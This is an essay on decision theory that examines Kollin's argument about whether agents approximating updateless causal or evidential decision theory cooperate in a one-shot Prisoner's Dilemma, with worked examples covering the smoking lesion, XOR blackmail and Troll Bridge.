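In the case that matters most to Kollin, which involves no psychologist, two agents accept the same updateless theory, each tries to follow it, and each knows this about the other. They play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither is a copy of the other. In a 2017 conversation with Soares, MIRI used nearly the same situation, a one-shot dilemma between two agents who know they are following FDT, to show where FDT departs from CDT. The same text summarizes FDT as choosing the output that would do the most good if every instance of the agent's algorithm produced it. Kollin argues that two agents can both follow FDT although neither is an instance of the other's algorithm.

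### The argument, premise by premise

Kollin starts by observing that no real agent implements ideal UDT. The ideal agent compares every possible policy across every way the world might be. That is far too much work for a finite mind, so a real agent takes shortcuts. She might estimate expected utility from a random sample of scenarios, use simplified probabilities, or rely on rules of thumb when a planning problem is too hard.

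He then assumes that two agents will take different shortcuts. He represents a decision theory as a table of situations and acts, which amounts to one long logical statement, the conjunction of all its entries. Two approximations whose tables differ in any entry are therefore different statements and need separate nodes in a dependency graph.

However, both approximations depend on the ideal theory. Kollin thinks of approximating as a function that takes the ideal theory and returns a cruder one, for example by adding random noise to its recommendations. Each agent then has some probability of doing what the ideal theory recommends, and that probability might reflect her computing power. Given the ideal theory's recommendation, one agent's errors carry no information about the other's. Kollin admits that he has no great argument for drawing the arrows this way, but he finds it intuitive.

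```
             ┌──> agent's approximation ──> agent's act
ideal theory ┤
             └──> other's approximation ──> other's act
```

A follower of UCDT, the version of UDT that uses logical counterfactuals, supposes that her own approximation had a different output. No arrow leads from her approximation to the other player's, so she holds the other's act fixed and defects, because defecting dominates. A follower of UEDT, the version that uses conditional probabilities, asks what her output is evidence for. If she cooperates, the ideal probably recommends cooperating, and in that case the other player probably cooperates too. She cooperates if the approximations are similar enough, provided that the other player is also approximating UEDT and that nothing she knows screens off the correlation.

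Kollin likens the UCDT follower to a causal theorist who cooperates only with a perfect physical duplicate. Treating agents as algorithms ignores more of the differences between them, which makes cooperation somewhat more likely. But in both cases, the agent controls the other's act only if the two are strictly the same thing under some description.

### Which node the agent may change

The argument depends on where the agent intervenes. Two approximators both depend on what the ideal theory recommends, just as two calculators of different designs both depend on the sum 6288 + 1048. If the agent could suppose that the ideal theory recommended something else, both players' acts would change, and she would have a reason to cooperate.

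An example from arithmetic suggests that she can't. Suppose two people work out 6288 + 1048 in their heads, and each gets it right nine times in ten. One of them writes 7336. If she had written 7346 instead, she would have made a slip in carrying, and the other would most likely still have written 7336. Her answer is evidence about the sum, but the sum doesn't depend on it. An agent trying to find out what the ideal theory recommends seems to be in the same position. A defender of FDT could reply that deciding is not like doing sums, since a deliberating agent is making up her mind and has no existing answer to get right. That is plausible for an ideal agent and her exact copy, but an approximator, as Kollin describes her, does have something to get right or wrong.

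Levinstein and Soares nonetheless intervene on the ideal in one of their own examples, although it doesn't involve twins. In Murder Lesion, a problem they take from the philosopher James Joyce, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people more likely to shoot and also makes them miss. Shooting is worth 10 without the lesion and −30 with it, and not shooting is worth 0. FDT is a fixed function, so a lesion can't alter what it recommends. Levinstein and Soares therefore add a separate node for the algorithm the agent actually runs. In one version of the story, this algorithm ignores FDT with probability y and otherwise follows it. They then vary FDT's recommendation. Recommending "shoot" is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 when the agent follows it, or 2 − 2y overall, so FDT recommends shooting.

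If two players usually do what FDT says, the same treatment would put both their algorithms below a single node, and FDT would recommend cooperating. Levinstein and Soares may have had something like this in mind when they wrote that a twin may run only a close approximation of the agent's algorithm, though they don't say so. The answer would be incomplete, because their node carries a particular probability function and a particular graph of dependencies, and two agents who approximate a theory differently are likely to differ in those as well. The problem with the sum also remains, since an approximator who varies the ideal's recommendation is evaluating a change that her own choice doesn't make. Kollin considers a repair in which she reasons as if she were the ideal, and concludes that it fails.

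### An example with numbers

The following example uses Kollin's assumptions but isn't from his essay, which gives no figures. As before, a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 3. The agent hasn't worked out what the ideal theory recommends, so she gives "cooperate" and "defect" a probability of 1/2 each. Each player follows the recommendation with probability r, independently of the other, and otherwise does the opposite.

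The players match when both follow the ideal or both depart from it. So P(C | C) is r² + (1 − r)², P(C | D) is 2r(1 − r), and the evidential gap is

g = r² + (1 − r)² − 2r(1 − r) = (2r − 1)²

The square appears because the evidence passes through two unreliable links, from the agent's act to the ideal and from the ideal to the other player's act. An evidentialist needs g above 1/3 to cooperate, which means r above about 0.79. The table gives the values of cooperating and defecting, in that order, for three ways of reasoning.

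| | r = 0.75 (g = 0.25) | r = 0.9 (g = 0.64) |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition on one's own act** | 1.875 against 2.125: defect | 2.46 against 1.54: cooperate |
| **Intervene on one's own approximation** | 1.5 against 2.5: defect | 1.5 against 2.5: defect |
| **Intervene on the ideal** | 2.5 against 1.5: cooperate | 2.8 against 1.2: cooperate |

The figures for r = 0.9 are the same as in the example of two players who ran one decision function and sometimes slipped. In that example, the shared node was the agent's own function, and the FDT agent cooperated. Here the shared node is a theory that both players are trying to follow, and the logi-causalist defects even though the probabilities are the same.

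Intervening on the ideal doesn't reproduce the evidentialist's choices either. An agent who reasons this way compares 1 + 2r with 3 − 2r, so she cooperates whenever r is above 1/2. She would cooperate even at r = 0.51, where the evidential gap is only 0.0004. The recommendation then hardly affects the other player's act, but it hardly affects her own either, so she loses almost nothing on average. This makes sense as advice to both players at once, but it is much less clear why a player who can settle only her own act should be guided by it.

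### Knowing the answer in advance

In practice a probability of 1/2 is hard to justify, because anyone who has studied UEDT closely enough to try to follow it will have a fair idea of what it recommends against a similar player. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the ideal recommends cooperating, and r is still 0.9. The other player now cooperates with probability 0.90 if she does and 0.83 if she doesn't, so the gap falls to about 0.07. Cooperating is worth 2.70 and defecting 3.50, so the evidentialist defects as well.

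This is because the agent could defect in two ways. The ideal could recommend defecting and she follows it (probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009), or the ideal could recommend cooperating and she departs from it (probability 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099). The second is eleven times as likely. If she defects, she has mostly learned that she made an error, and her errors are not evidence about the other player. Her near-certainty about the ideal's recommendation screens off nearly all of the correlation, and full certainty would screen off the rest.

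For any probability p that the ideal recommends cooperating, the gap is

g = (2r − 1)² · p(1 − p) / [r(1 − r) + (2r − 1)² · p(1 − p)]

When r is 0.9, an evidentialist stops cooperating once she is more than about 92% sure of the recommendation, whichever act it favours. A more accurate approximator can be surer and still cooperate. If r is 0.99 and she is 99% sure, the gap is 0.49 and she cooperates, because her defecting would be equally likely to follow the ideal's recommendation or to be a mistake.

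This weakens the contrast Kollin draws at the end of his essay, where he writes that correlational reasoning "is not brittle in this way". He adds the condition that nothing screens off the correlation, but that condition is likely to fail precisely when both agents understand the theory they are approximating. The evidentialist still cooperates when the two algorithms differ slightly, but may stop if the agents know much about the theory behind them.

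An updateless evidentialist can answer this. Under UEDT, she evaluates her options from an earlier standpoint, at which she may have known less about logic as well as observed less. If the ideal seemed equally likely to recommend either option from that standpoint, the gap is 0.64 again and she cooperates. Kollin can use this answer because his conclusion concerns UEDT, but the cooperation then depends as much on updatelessness as on conditional probability. It also depends on choosing the right standpoint, which Demski considered an unsolved problem. She has to set aside what the ideal recommends but keep her knowledge of how much the other player resembles her, since without that knowledge she may lose the correlation again.

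In the example, r is supposed to describe what both players really do. But if both are 99% sure of the recommendation and both do the calculation above, both will defect, and then they aren't following the ideal nine times in ten. A player who defers to the ideal, without redoing the calculation from her own probabilities, will cooperate. So an agent can approximate UEDT by copying its verdicts or by copying its method, and the two approaches can lead to opposite choices.

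Kollin also points out that a high correlation doesn't help agents who approximate UEDT so badly that they fail to take it into account. Working out every correlation takes a lot of computation, and in most decisions an agent who considers only the effects of her acts will do roughly what EDT recommends anyway. He therefore suggests that causal reasoning may be a way to approximate evidential reasoning with less computation. If so, a follower of UEDT with little computing power might behave much like a follower of UCDT, and two such followers of UEDT might defect against each other.

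### The algorithms might be identical after all

A logi-causalist can point out that she doesn't know that the other player's algorithm differs from hers. Let e be her credence that the two are identical. If they are, the other's act changes along with hers when she supposes a different output. If they aren't, it stays as it was. Supposing that she cooperates instead of defecting then costs her 1 and raises the probability that the other cooperates by e, which is worth 3e. She cooperates when e is greater than 1/3, or for any cost c and benefit b, when

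e > c / b

This is the evidentialist's rule with the probability of identity in place of the evidential gap.

Kollin accepts the reply in principle but thinks e will be too small, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference between them prevents cooperation. In a footnote he wonders whether Levinstein and Soares had this reply in mind when they said that a close approximation is enough, and he rejects it for the same reason.

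The probability of running the same algorithm that two agents need in order to cooperate depends on the payoffs. If the threshold is 1/3, two agents who developed separately are unlikely to reach it. For the twins in Yudkowsky and Soares, who stand to gain $1,000,000 at a cost of $1,000, the threshold is one in a thousand. If the other player's cooperation were worth a million times what the agent gives up, a probability of one in a million would be enough. So despite the brittleness, a follower of UCDT may cooperate with a near-copy who almost certainly runs a different algorithm, provided she stands to gain enough relative to what she gives up.

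Still, e can shrink very fast. If two algorithms can differ only in ten independent design choices, each with two equally likely options, the chance that they match in all ten is 1 in 1,024, just below the threshold of one in a thousand. With twenty such choices, it is less than one in a million, and a realistic approximation of a decision theory would surely involve more than twenty. But some approximations may be much more common than others, so e could be non-negligible even though infinitely many approximations are possible. For example, two agents might have installed the same program. They might also have settled on the same simple rule for problems of this kind, but that wouldn't count by Kollin's standard, which requires the whole table to match.

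The reply also gives the logi-causalist a strange reason to cooperate, because her choice depends only on the chance that the two algorithms are identical and not on how similar they are. Suppose an agent puts e, the probability that they are identical, at 0.2, and that the gap would be 0.5 if they differed. If her own act tells her nothing about whether they are identical, an evidentialist's overall gap is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. With the payoffs of Yudkowsky and Soares, both theorists cooperate. Now suppose she learns that the algorithms differ in one trivial respect, such as how they round the last decimal place. The evidentialist's gap falls to 0.5, and she still cooperates. The logi-causalist's e falls to zero, so she defects, even though the other player resembles her almost as closely as she had hoped.

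### What the defenders of FDT have claimed

Supporters of these theories have often written as if similarity were enough. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) presents timeless decision theory as a justification for cooperating in the one-shot dilemma "against similar players". According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), if two players' decisions are 80% correlated, then supposing that FDT outputs "cooperate" makes the agent certain to cooperate and her opponent 80% likely to. If the opponent is 20% likely to cooperate when FDT outputs "defect", cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.6 with the payoffs used here.

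The difficulty is that an evidentialist would get exactly these figures. Kollin's two approximators also match 80% of the time when r is about 0.89, yet on his graph, intervening on one has no effect on the other. An 80% correlation therefore doesn't determine whether the opponent's act is downstream of the agent's algorithm, and the paper has to assume that it is to get 0.8 from an intervention.

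Both the 2017 workshop version and the later journal manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* contain the phrase "a close approximation", to which Kollin objects. Shortly after that phrase, Levinstein and Soares drop the qualification and write that the agent has control over her twin's algorithm "because those are the same algorithm".

They return to the point later in the paper, writing that if a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent, the two outputs should still vary together in the agent's counterfactual reasoning. They add that FDT needs a notion of similarity between distinct but related algorithms, and that nobody has a full theory of it yet. So Kollin is right that the paper gives no explanation, but it seems fairer to read the remark about the twin as a condition that a finished theory would have to meet than as something they claim to have derived.

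In a footnote, Levinstein and Soares suggest that an agent can partly infer these dependencies from her conditional probabilities, because FDT uses the same kind of graph as Pearl. This doesn't give Kollin's players the missing link. Their acts are correlated, but they become independent once we know what the ideal theory recommends, which counts against a direct arrow between the two approximations. The probabilities alone would allow an arrow from the agent's output to the ideal theory's recommendation, and from there to the other player. But that first arrow is implausible, because what the ideal theory recommends doesn't depend on how well she approximates it.

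Levinstein and Soares also make the point with an easier case, that of a predictor. A predictor who models the agent is downstream of her, however rough the model, whereas a fellow player who approximates the same theory is not. Kollin allows that one player may sometimes be related to another as a predictor is to an agent. Suppose the second player's approximation copies the first player's recommendations with some noise. An arrow then leads from the first to the second, and Kollin thinks that two followers of UCDT could arguably cooperate. But the arrow goes only one way, so while the first player has a reason to cooperate, the second has no influence over the first and will cooperate only as long as she keeps copying.

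*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a February 2024 Q&A about cooperating with distant agents, is more cautious. It says that FDT lacks a clear formalisation, so it is uncertain whether and how the logical connection extends from full copies to near-copies. Its best guess is that FDT's proponents at least *want* their theory to recommend cooperating with a near-copy. A footnote cites Kollin's essay and suggests that they might have to put forward a new theory to get that result. The guess about what proponents want is probably correct, given how Levinstein and Soares write, but Kollin's argument is about their existing theory.

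Some of the apparent disagreement is only about names. Late in 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed a dilemma in which two civilisations see each other through a wormhole and will never meet again. Each picks one person to play. A player who cooperates takes a 1% risk of dying, and a player who defects imposes a 2% risk on the other. An evidentialist who cares only about her own survival will therefore cooperate only if the probability that the other player cooperates is more than 1/2 higher given that she cooperates than given that she defects. Christiano thought that this gap was probably not zero but might be extremely small, and that what the player had already seen, such as other people playing the game, would screen off much of the correlation. He added that the gap was likely to be much larger for someone using UDT.

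A commenter questioned this last claim, expecting the effect to be minor if UDT meant roughly the same as FDT, because logical causation seemed so brittle. Christiano answered that by UDT he meant an updateless version of EDT. He was therefore not claiming that logical counterfactuals apply to near-copies, and his view is compatible with Kollin's. But his doubts about the size of the gap are a problem for evidentialists. Although they can cooperate with a near-copy in principle, strangers may have no good way to tell whether they resemble each other closely enough.

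### Agents who never started from the ideal

All of this assumes that the players start with an ideal theory and simplify it to fit their limits. Kollin calls this a "top-down" approximation and concedes that it may not be the most realistic kind. An agent might instead start with a few basic principles of choice and come closer to the ideal as she gains knowledge and resources. In his example, two developers each choose the initial principles for an AI system. The systems grow more capable, perhaps by modifying themselves, and later play a game against each other.

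The correlation between such systems could be much lower, because their developers may have chosen slightly different principles and accidents during development may have increased the differences. Kollin accepts that the systems might fail to cooperate even if both were developing toward UEDT. He denies that this helps UCDT, because the case for logical influence between systems that don't derive from a common ideal is even weaker. He also thinks that they might converge as they develop, in which case he would want them to converge on UEDT.

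His assumption that the players' errors are independent could also fail in the other direction. Two agents who learned the same shortcuts will tend to make the same mistakes. In the numerical example, if both followed the ideal only three times in four but always erred together, their acts would match every time and the gap would rise from 0.25 to 1. An evidentialist can account for this without changing her method. A logi-causalist would have to identify what the two agents have in common and explain why her choice determines it.

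### Unequal positions

Kollin's players are also in identical situations, which real players seldom are. Even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, two people will usually value the outcomes at least slightly differently. This is a difficulty for the logi-causalist even if both agents follow the ideal theory perfectly. Agents in different situations act on different rows of the theory's table, so an agent who considers changing only her own row leaves the other agent's row unchanged.

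*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that FDT's node includes the agent's own observations. An FDT agent doesn't intervene on what FDT recommends to agents in the same scenario who have observed something else. An agent who could commit beforehand would choose a single policy for herself and any clones who might make different observations, so she might commit to an act that FDT later advises against.

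Kollin thinks that ideal followers of UCDT can solve this by choosing the policy "if I am player 1, cooperate; if I am player 2, cooperate" before they know which player they will be. Choosing between policies is a symmetric problem even when the original game isn't, so each ideal player's choice determines the policy of both. He compares the idea to the work of John Rawls and John Harsanyi, who asked what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society.

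Kollin expects asymmetry to make cooperation harder on either view for agents who only approximate the ideal. The thresholds show how this can happen to an evidentialist. Suppose that she estimates a gap of 0.4 and her ratio of cost to benefit is 1/3, so she is inclined to cooperate. The other player reasons as she does and estimates the same gap, but his ratio is 1/2, so by his rule he should defect. Once she works this out, she has information about his choice that doesn't depend on hers, and 0.4 is no longer the right estimate of the gap. So she needs him to resemble her in what he stands to gain or lose as well as in how he thinks.

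### Whether defecting counts against a theory

Two followers of UEDT who cooperate get 3 each, and two followers of UCDT who defect get 1 each. Kollin writes that "there is no objective performance metric" for choosing between the theories, so he doesn't conclude from these payoffs that UEDT is better. Each theory is correct by its own standard, since UEDT maximises expected utility with conditional probabilities and UCDT maximises it with logical counterfactuals. A follower of UCDT could borrow Schwarz's defence of the causal theorist and say that which pairs of agents do well is a separate question from what one of them should do. She could add that she gets 4 whenever she meets somebody who cooperates with her by mistake.

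This defence would be awkward for a supporter of FDT. Levinstein and Soares recommend their theory partly because its followers outperform causal theorists when others can predict them accurately, and they count the better outcome of mutual cooperation in the twin dilemma in its favour. If an FDT agent gets 1 point against every twin who isn't an exact copy, she does no better against those twins than a causal theorist. If her defenders say the comparison is unfair, they can't use it against CDT either.

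Kollin starts from the premise that a reasonable theory should recommend cooperating with a similar opponent, even one who isn't identical. He doesn't argue for this premise. A causal theorist will reject it, and so might a logi-causalist who is willing to defect against near-copies. Kollin concludes that, for anyone who accepts it, UEDT is preferable to UCDT, all else being equal. He notes that all else may not be equal, because people generally think UCDT gives the right answer in a problem called Troll Bridge, though he is unsure what to make of it.

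## Correlations that arguably should not guide a choice

A logi-causalist who defects against a near-copy forgoes gains that an evidentialist could get. She can accept that loss if some correlations are bad guides to action, because a theory that counts every correlation also counts the bad ones. David Lewis made this complaint about evidential decision theory in 1981, writing that it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

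Her view also supplies a test for whether a correlation between an agent's act and an event the agent cares about should guide the agent's choice. It should if the correlation runs *through* the agent's deliberation, meaning that the event depends on what the agent concludes, as an exact copy's act does. It should not if the correlation *bypasses* that deliberation, meaning that some earlier fact influences the act and also influences the event by another route, which would be the same whatever the agent concluded.

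### The smoking lesion

Levinstein and Soares trace the best-known example to a 1980 book by Brian Skyrms. In this example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes cancer and, by a separate mechanism, makes people more likely to smoke. The question is whether someone who slightly enjoys smoking and badly wants to avoid cancer should smoke.

In a numerical example, a fifth of people carry the gene. Every carrier gets cancer and nobody else does. Nine in ten carriers feel an urge to smoke, compared with one in ten non-carriers. Nine in ten people with the urge smoke, compared with one in ten people without it. The agent values smoking at 1 and cancer at −100.

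It follows that 82% of carriers and 18% of non-carriers smoke, and that 53% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers carry the gene. The table shows how the agent values each act, depending on what she takes into account.

| What the agent takes into account | Chance of the gene if she smokes / abstains | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her act | 53% / 5% | −52 | −5 |
| Her act and a felt urge | 69% / 69% | −68 | −69 |
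| Her act and the absence of an urge | 3% / 3% | −2 | −3 |
| Neither (CDT and FDT) | 20% / 20% | −19 | −20 |

If she conditions on her act alone, she abstains, and almost everyone thinks this is a mistake. She either has the gene or doesn't, and abstaining only deprives her of a small pleasure. CDT and FDT agree here, since the gene depends neither on her act nor on the output of her algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the evidentialist's error is using conditional probabilities instead of counterfactuals.

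*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) uses the problem as its running example because the answer is relatively uncontroversial. It proposes judging a decision theory by how well a population would do if everyone had to follow it. With the numbers above, people would average −19 if they all smoked and −20 if they all abstained, so a theory that recommends smoking does better, even though the abstainers in a mixed population are much healthier than the smokers.

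### The tickle defence

Many evidentialists agree that the agent should smoke and deny that their theory forbids it. Their usual argument is the *tickle defence*, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s and Arif Ahmed endorses in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). The gene presumably gets people to smoke by giving them a desire to smoke (the "tickle"), and an agent can tell whether she has that desire. Once she knows, her knowledge screens off the correlation, so her act gives her no further evidence about the gene. The two middle rows of the table show this case, where smoking comes out ahead by 1.

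The defence works only if the gene acts through desire and the agent knows her own desires. Schwarz examines both assumptions in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a discussion of Ahmed's chapter. Bas van Fraassen once suggested that the gene might instead affect whether an intention to smoke results in smoking. Ahmed answers, and Schwarz agrees, that the agent is then really choosing whether to *try* to smoke, and that trying is not evidence of the gene.

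Schwarz is more worried about self-knowledge. In decision theory, an agent should choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, and she can do this without knowing what they are. Ahmed suggests that she would learn this while deliberating, since deciding to smoke would make her confident that she will smoke. Schwarz replies that this comes too late. As long as she is unsure what she will do, smoking would still be bad news. Once she is sure, she has already decided, and the evidential value of abstaining is undefined.

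Another of Ahmed's arguments doesn't depend on introspection. Suppose the agent knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and knows that if she abstains it will be for that reason. Then abstaining would show only that she avoids bad news, which has nothing to do with her genes. But then smoking isn't worse news than abstaining, which contradicts the supposition.

Schwarz answers this by adding detail to the story. Carriers now crave smoking so strongly that they would rather smoke and have cancer than avoid both. Everyone else has at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent lacks the gene, but she doesn't know this, and she can't tell by introspection how strong her desire is. Since every carrier smokes, abstaining would be excellent evidence that she is healthy, so EDT recommends it. Ahmed's argument doesn't apply, because she doesn't know whether smoking is bad news by her own preferences.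 Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the story is coherent, though he can't see what is wrong with it.

Lewis and Skyrms argued in the early 1980s that such attempts to reconcile the two theories fail. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), Simon Huttegger has since developed a theory of deliberation that again brings the two theories' recommendations together.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defines Newcomb's problem in a way that rules out tickles. Nothing a participant knows, including a felt inclination towards one box, may change how accurate she takes the predictor to be given her choice. He argues that she should take both boxes if the predictor exploits statistical patterns among people. A nearly perfect predictor, he thinks, would have to simulate her thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, she can't tell whether she is the simulated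 participant, whose choice *causes* the prediction, so even a causal theorist should take one box. Neal treats simulation and mere correlation differently, much as FDT does, but his argument uses only ordinary causes and uncertainty about who one is.

The logi-causalist's test gives the popular answer that the agent should smoke. The gene affects her desires and therefore her deliberation, but it causes cancer by a route that her conclusion can't alter. In Kollin's case of two approximators, the ideal theory likewise affects the agent's deliberation, but it influences the other player's act by a route that her conclusion can't alter. A logi-causalist can therefore give the same reason for smoking and for defecting. An evidentialist who smokes but cooperates has to appeal to a difference in what the agent knows in the two cases. A felt urge to smoke screens off the gene, but the agent may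 have no comparable clue to what the ideal theory recommends. If she does have one, by the same reasoning she should defect.

### Robots that don't know what they like

Demski thinks the standard smoking problem is badly posed. Carriers of the lesion are stipulated to smoke more often, but if everyone in the story follows EDT and knows the facts, no one will smoke and the correlation disappears. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* he tries to build a version without this defect. He starts from a possible justification of CDT, which is that EDT and CDT might always agree if agents could condition on everything that goes into their decisions. Real agents can't, and CDT may correct for this by cutting the links that full self-knowledge would have screened off.

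His agents are robots of two types, built in equal numbers. Smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover and −1 to the others, and every robot values being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys all the smoke-lovers, whether or not they smoke. Each robot uses its utility function to calculate what to do, but the part that forms beliefs can't access that function or observe the calculation, so there is no tickle. All the robots occasionally smoke at random, which ensures that neither act has probability zero.

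Suppose the robots are evidentialists. If smoke-lovers smoked no more often than the others, smoking would carry no information, and the smoke-lovers would start to smoke. If they all smoked, smoking would be a near-certain sign of destruction, and they would stop. One reader of the post calculated that they settle at 1.5 times the rate of random smoking. A robot that smokes is then a smoke-lover with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. The extra 0.1 probability of destruction lowers expected utility by 10, which exactly cancels the pleasure of smoking. A smoke-lover that followed CDT would value smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining at −50, so it would smoke.

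The evidentialist robots give up the pleasure, and the hunter still destroys all the smoke-lovers. Demski adds that updatelessness doesn't help, because a robot can't change the answer by going back to a standpoint from which it knew less. So this example, unlike the ordinary smoking lesion, seems to count against UEDT as well.

Another reader of the post reversed the example by changing the payoffs. A smoke-lover that smokes gets 10 if the hunter destroys it afterwards and −90 if it survives. The other type loses 100 by smoking in either case, and abstaining is worth 0. Only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke, so an evidentialist smoke-lover infers that it will be destroyed, smokes, and gets 10. A causal theorist that puts the chance of being a smoke-lover at one half values smoking at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, so it abstains and gets 0. A third reader defended the causal robot, arguing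 that it shouldn't gamble on a type it has no legitimate way to know.

The reader who reversed the payoffs also thought both versions were inconsistent. Each robot considers the possibility that it is not a smoke-lover, but still uses a smoke-lover's utilities to value the outcomes in that case. If it valued the outcomes in each case with the utilities it would have in that case, its act would give it no information about its type. Demski calls the robots a bad design and offers them only as a toy model of self-ignorance. They show that an evidentialist can go wrong when her calculations use something her beliefs don't include, but it is less clear that counterfactual reasoning is the right fix.

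The logi-causalist has trouble with self-knowledge too, because her test requires her to know how a trait is connected to her reasoning. Levinstein and Soares discuss the philosopher Andy Egan's example of a button that kills all psychopaths. The agent would like to press it, but she is confident that only a psychopath would do so, and she very much doesn't want to die. If being a psychopath is a matter of how one would act in various circumstances, it depends on her algorithm. An FDT agent then reasons that pressing the button would make her a psychopath, so she refrains. In a footnote, they allow another model, in which psychopathy controls her act without going through her reasoning. On that model, she should ignore the correlation and consider only how likely she is to be a psychopath beforehand, so she might press. Everyone in the story may behave the same way under both models.

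### Blackmail by exclusive "or"

Levinstein and Soares prefer a different case against EDT, called XOR blackmail, partly because evidentialists cannot answer it with the tickle defense. XOR is the logical operator "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, credit the case to a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein.

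The agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and works out what she would do on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these holds:

- the rumour is false, and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter;
- the rumour is true, and she will not pay on receiving it.

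The letter explains this rule and asks for the money. It arrives. Should she pay?

An evidentialist who has read the letter reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000, and that if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. So she pays, even though she can see that paying does nothing to the termites.

An FDT agent notices that her algorithm's output affects whether the predictor sends the letter but not whether the house has termites. With t for the probability of termites, which is the same on either supposition, Levinstein and Soares give her these sums:

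- pay: −1,001,000 · t − 1,000 · (1 − t)
- refuse: −1,000,000 · t

Refusing is better by $1,000 whatever t is. A causal theorist refuses as well, since her act has no effect on the house.

In these calculations, the payer loses $1,000 even when no letter arrives. Comparing whole policies before any letter arrives corrects this. Suppose the probability of termites is 1%.

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
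|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay if the letter comes** | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| **Refuse if the letter comes** | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

An evidentialist can fill in the table with ordinary conditional probabilities, without logical counterfactuals, because a policy of paying is no evidence about termites before the letter arrives. So an updateless evidentialist refuses. Even an ordinary evidentialist, if asked in advance, would pay up to $990 to bind herself to refuse.

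The correlation exists only because of the letter. If someone tosses two fair coins out of sight and reports only the tosses in which they land differently, each coin's result can be inferred from the other's, though neither coin affects the other and nothing affects both. Similarly, the predictor's rule selects certain combinations of house and character, so an agent who updates on the letter finds a correlation between paying and having a sound house that wasn't there before. Updatelessness removes this correlation, which knowledge created, whereas earlier it restored one that knowledge had screened off.

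Demski had long considered XOR blackmail the main effective argument for CDT over EDT. He dropped this view in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* because updateless EDT also gets the answer right and he wanted an updateless theory anyway. Causal or logical counterfactuals are each sufficient for refusing to pay the blackmailer, but neither is necessary, so the problem gives a reason to avoid *updateful* EDT but no reason to prefer updateless CDT to updateless EDT. An evidentialist who goes updateless for this reason also has to pay in counterfactual mugging.

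The test about deliberation gives the right verdict, but its two categories don't quite fit this case. Whether the house has termites doesn't depend on what the agent concludes, though the letter does, so an FDT agent rightly ignores the correlation between the termites and her act. But that correlation doesn't require an earlier fact that influences both her act and the house. The category of correlations that don't depend on her conclusion therefore has to include those produced by selection as well as those with a common source.

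Isaacs and Levinstein think their example of the same fault is better because it doesn't require an exotic predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is either red or green. The probability of red is 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. The kidnappers then erase his memory, and he knows he always makes the same decision when he sees red.

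John now sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he gives torture a probability of 0.9. If he is someone who pays, the light may be red only because he paid earlier, so the probability is between 0.5 and 0.9. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though paying only makes the light less informative. The calculation assumes that seeing red *now* tells him more than that he sees red at least once, and some philosophers reject this assumption.

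Isaacs and Levinstein use the example against classic EDT. An updateless evidentialist seems to escape it for the same reason as before. If she evaluates the two policies from before the first light, tails has probability one half under each, so the policy of paying only costs her money.

### Troll Bridge

Going back to an earlier standpoint is harder when the troublesome knowledge is logical. Sam Eisenstat found a problem of this kind, and Demski wrote it up in 2019 as *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge or stay put. A troll will blow up the bridge if she crosses for a bad reason, which in the basic version means crossing when the logic she reasons with is inconsistent. Staying is worth 0, crossing safely is worth 10 and being blown up is worth −10.

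The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. An inconsistent system proves every statement, and a consistent system that includes PA can't prove its own consistency. The agent looks for proofs of the form "if I do this, I get that much" and takes the act with the highest payoff she can prove. If she finds no such proof, she stays.

The argument uses Löb's theorem: for any statement X, PA proves X whenever it proves "if PA proves X, then X". Here, X is "if the agent crosses, she gets −10".

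1. Suppose that PA proves X, and that she crosses.
2. PA also proves that staying is worth 0. By her own rule, then, she crosses only if PA has proved that crossing is worth at least 0.
3. PA has now proved two different payoffs for crossing, and so it proves that she doesn't cross.
4. But she does cross, and PA can show this by following her program. PA is therefore inconsistent.
5. So the troll blows up the bridge and she gets −10. It follows that if PA proves X, then X is true.
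6. PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves X, then X". By Löb's theorem, it proves X.

The agent finds the proof of X and stays. The fifth step shows, from the agent's program and the troll's rule, that if PA proves X, then X is true. The argument doesn't assume this for everything PA proves, although a reader of *pitfalls with proofs*, which retells it in plain words, thought it did. A commenter on Demski's post worried that his wording applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. The order of steps above avoids this by dropping that supposition in the fifth step.

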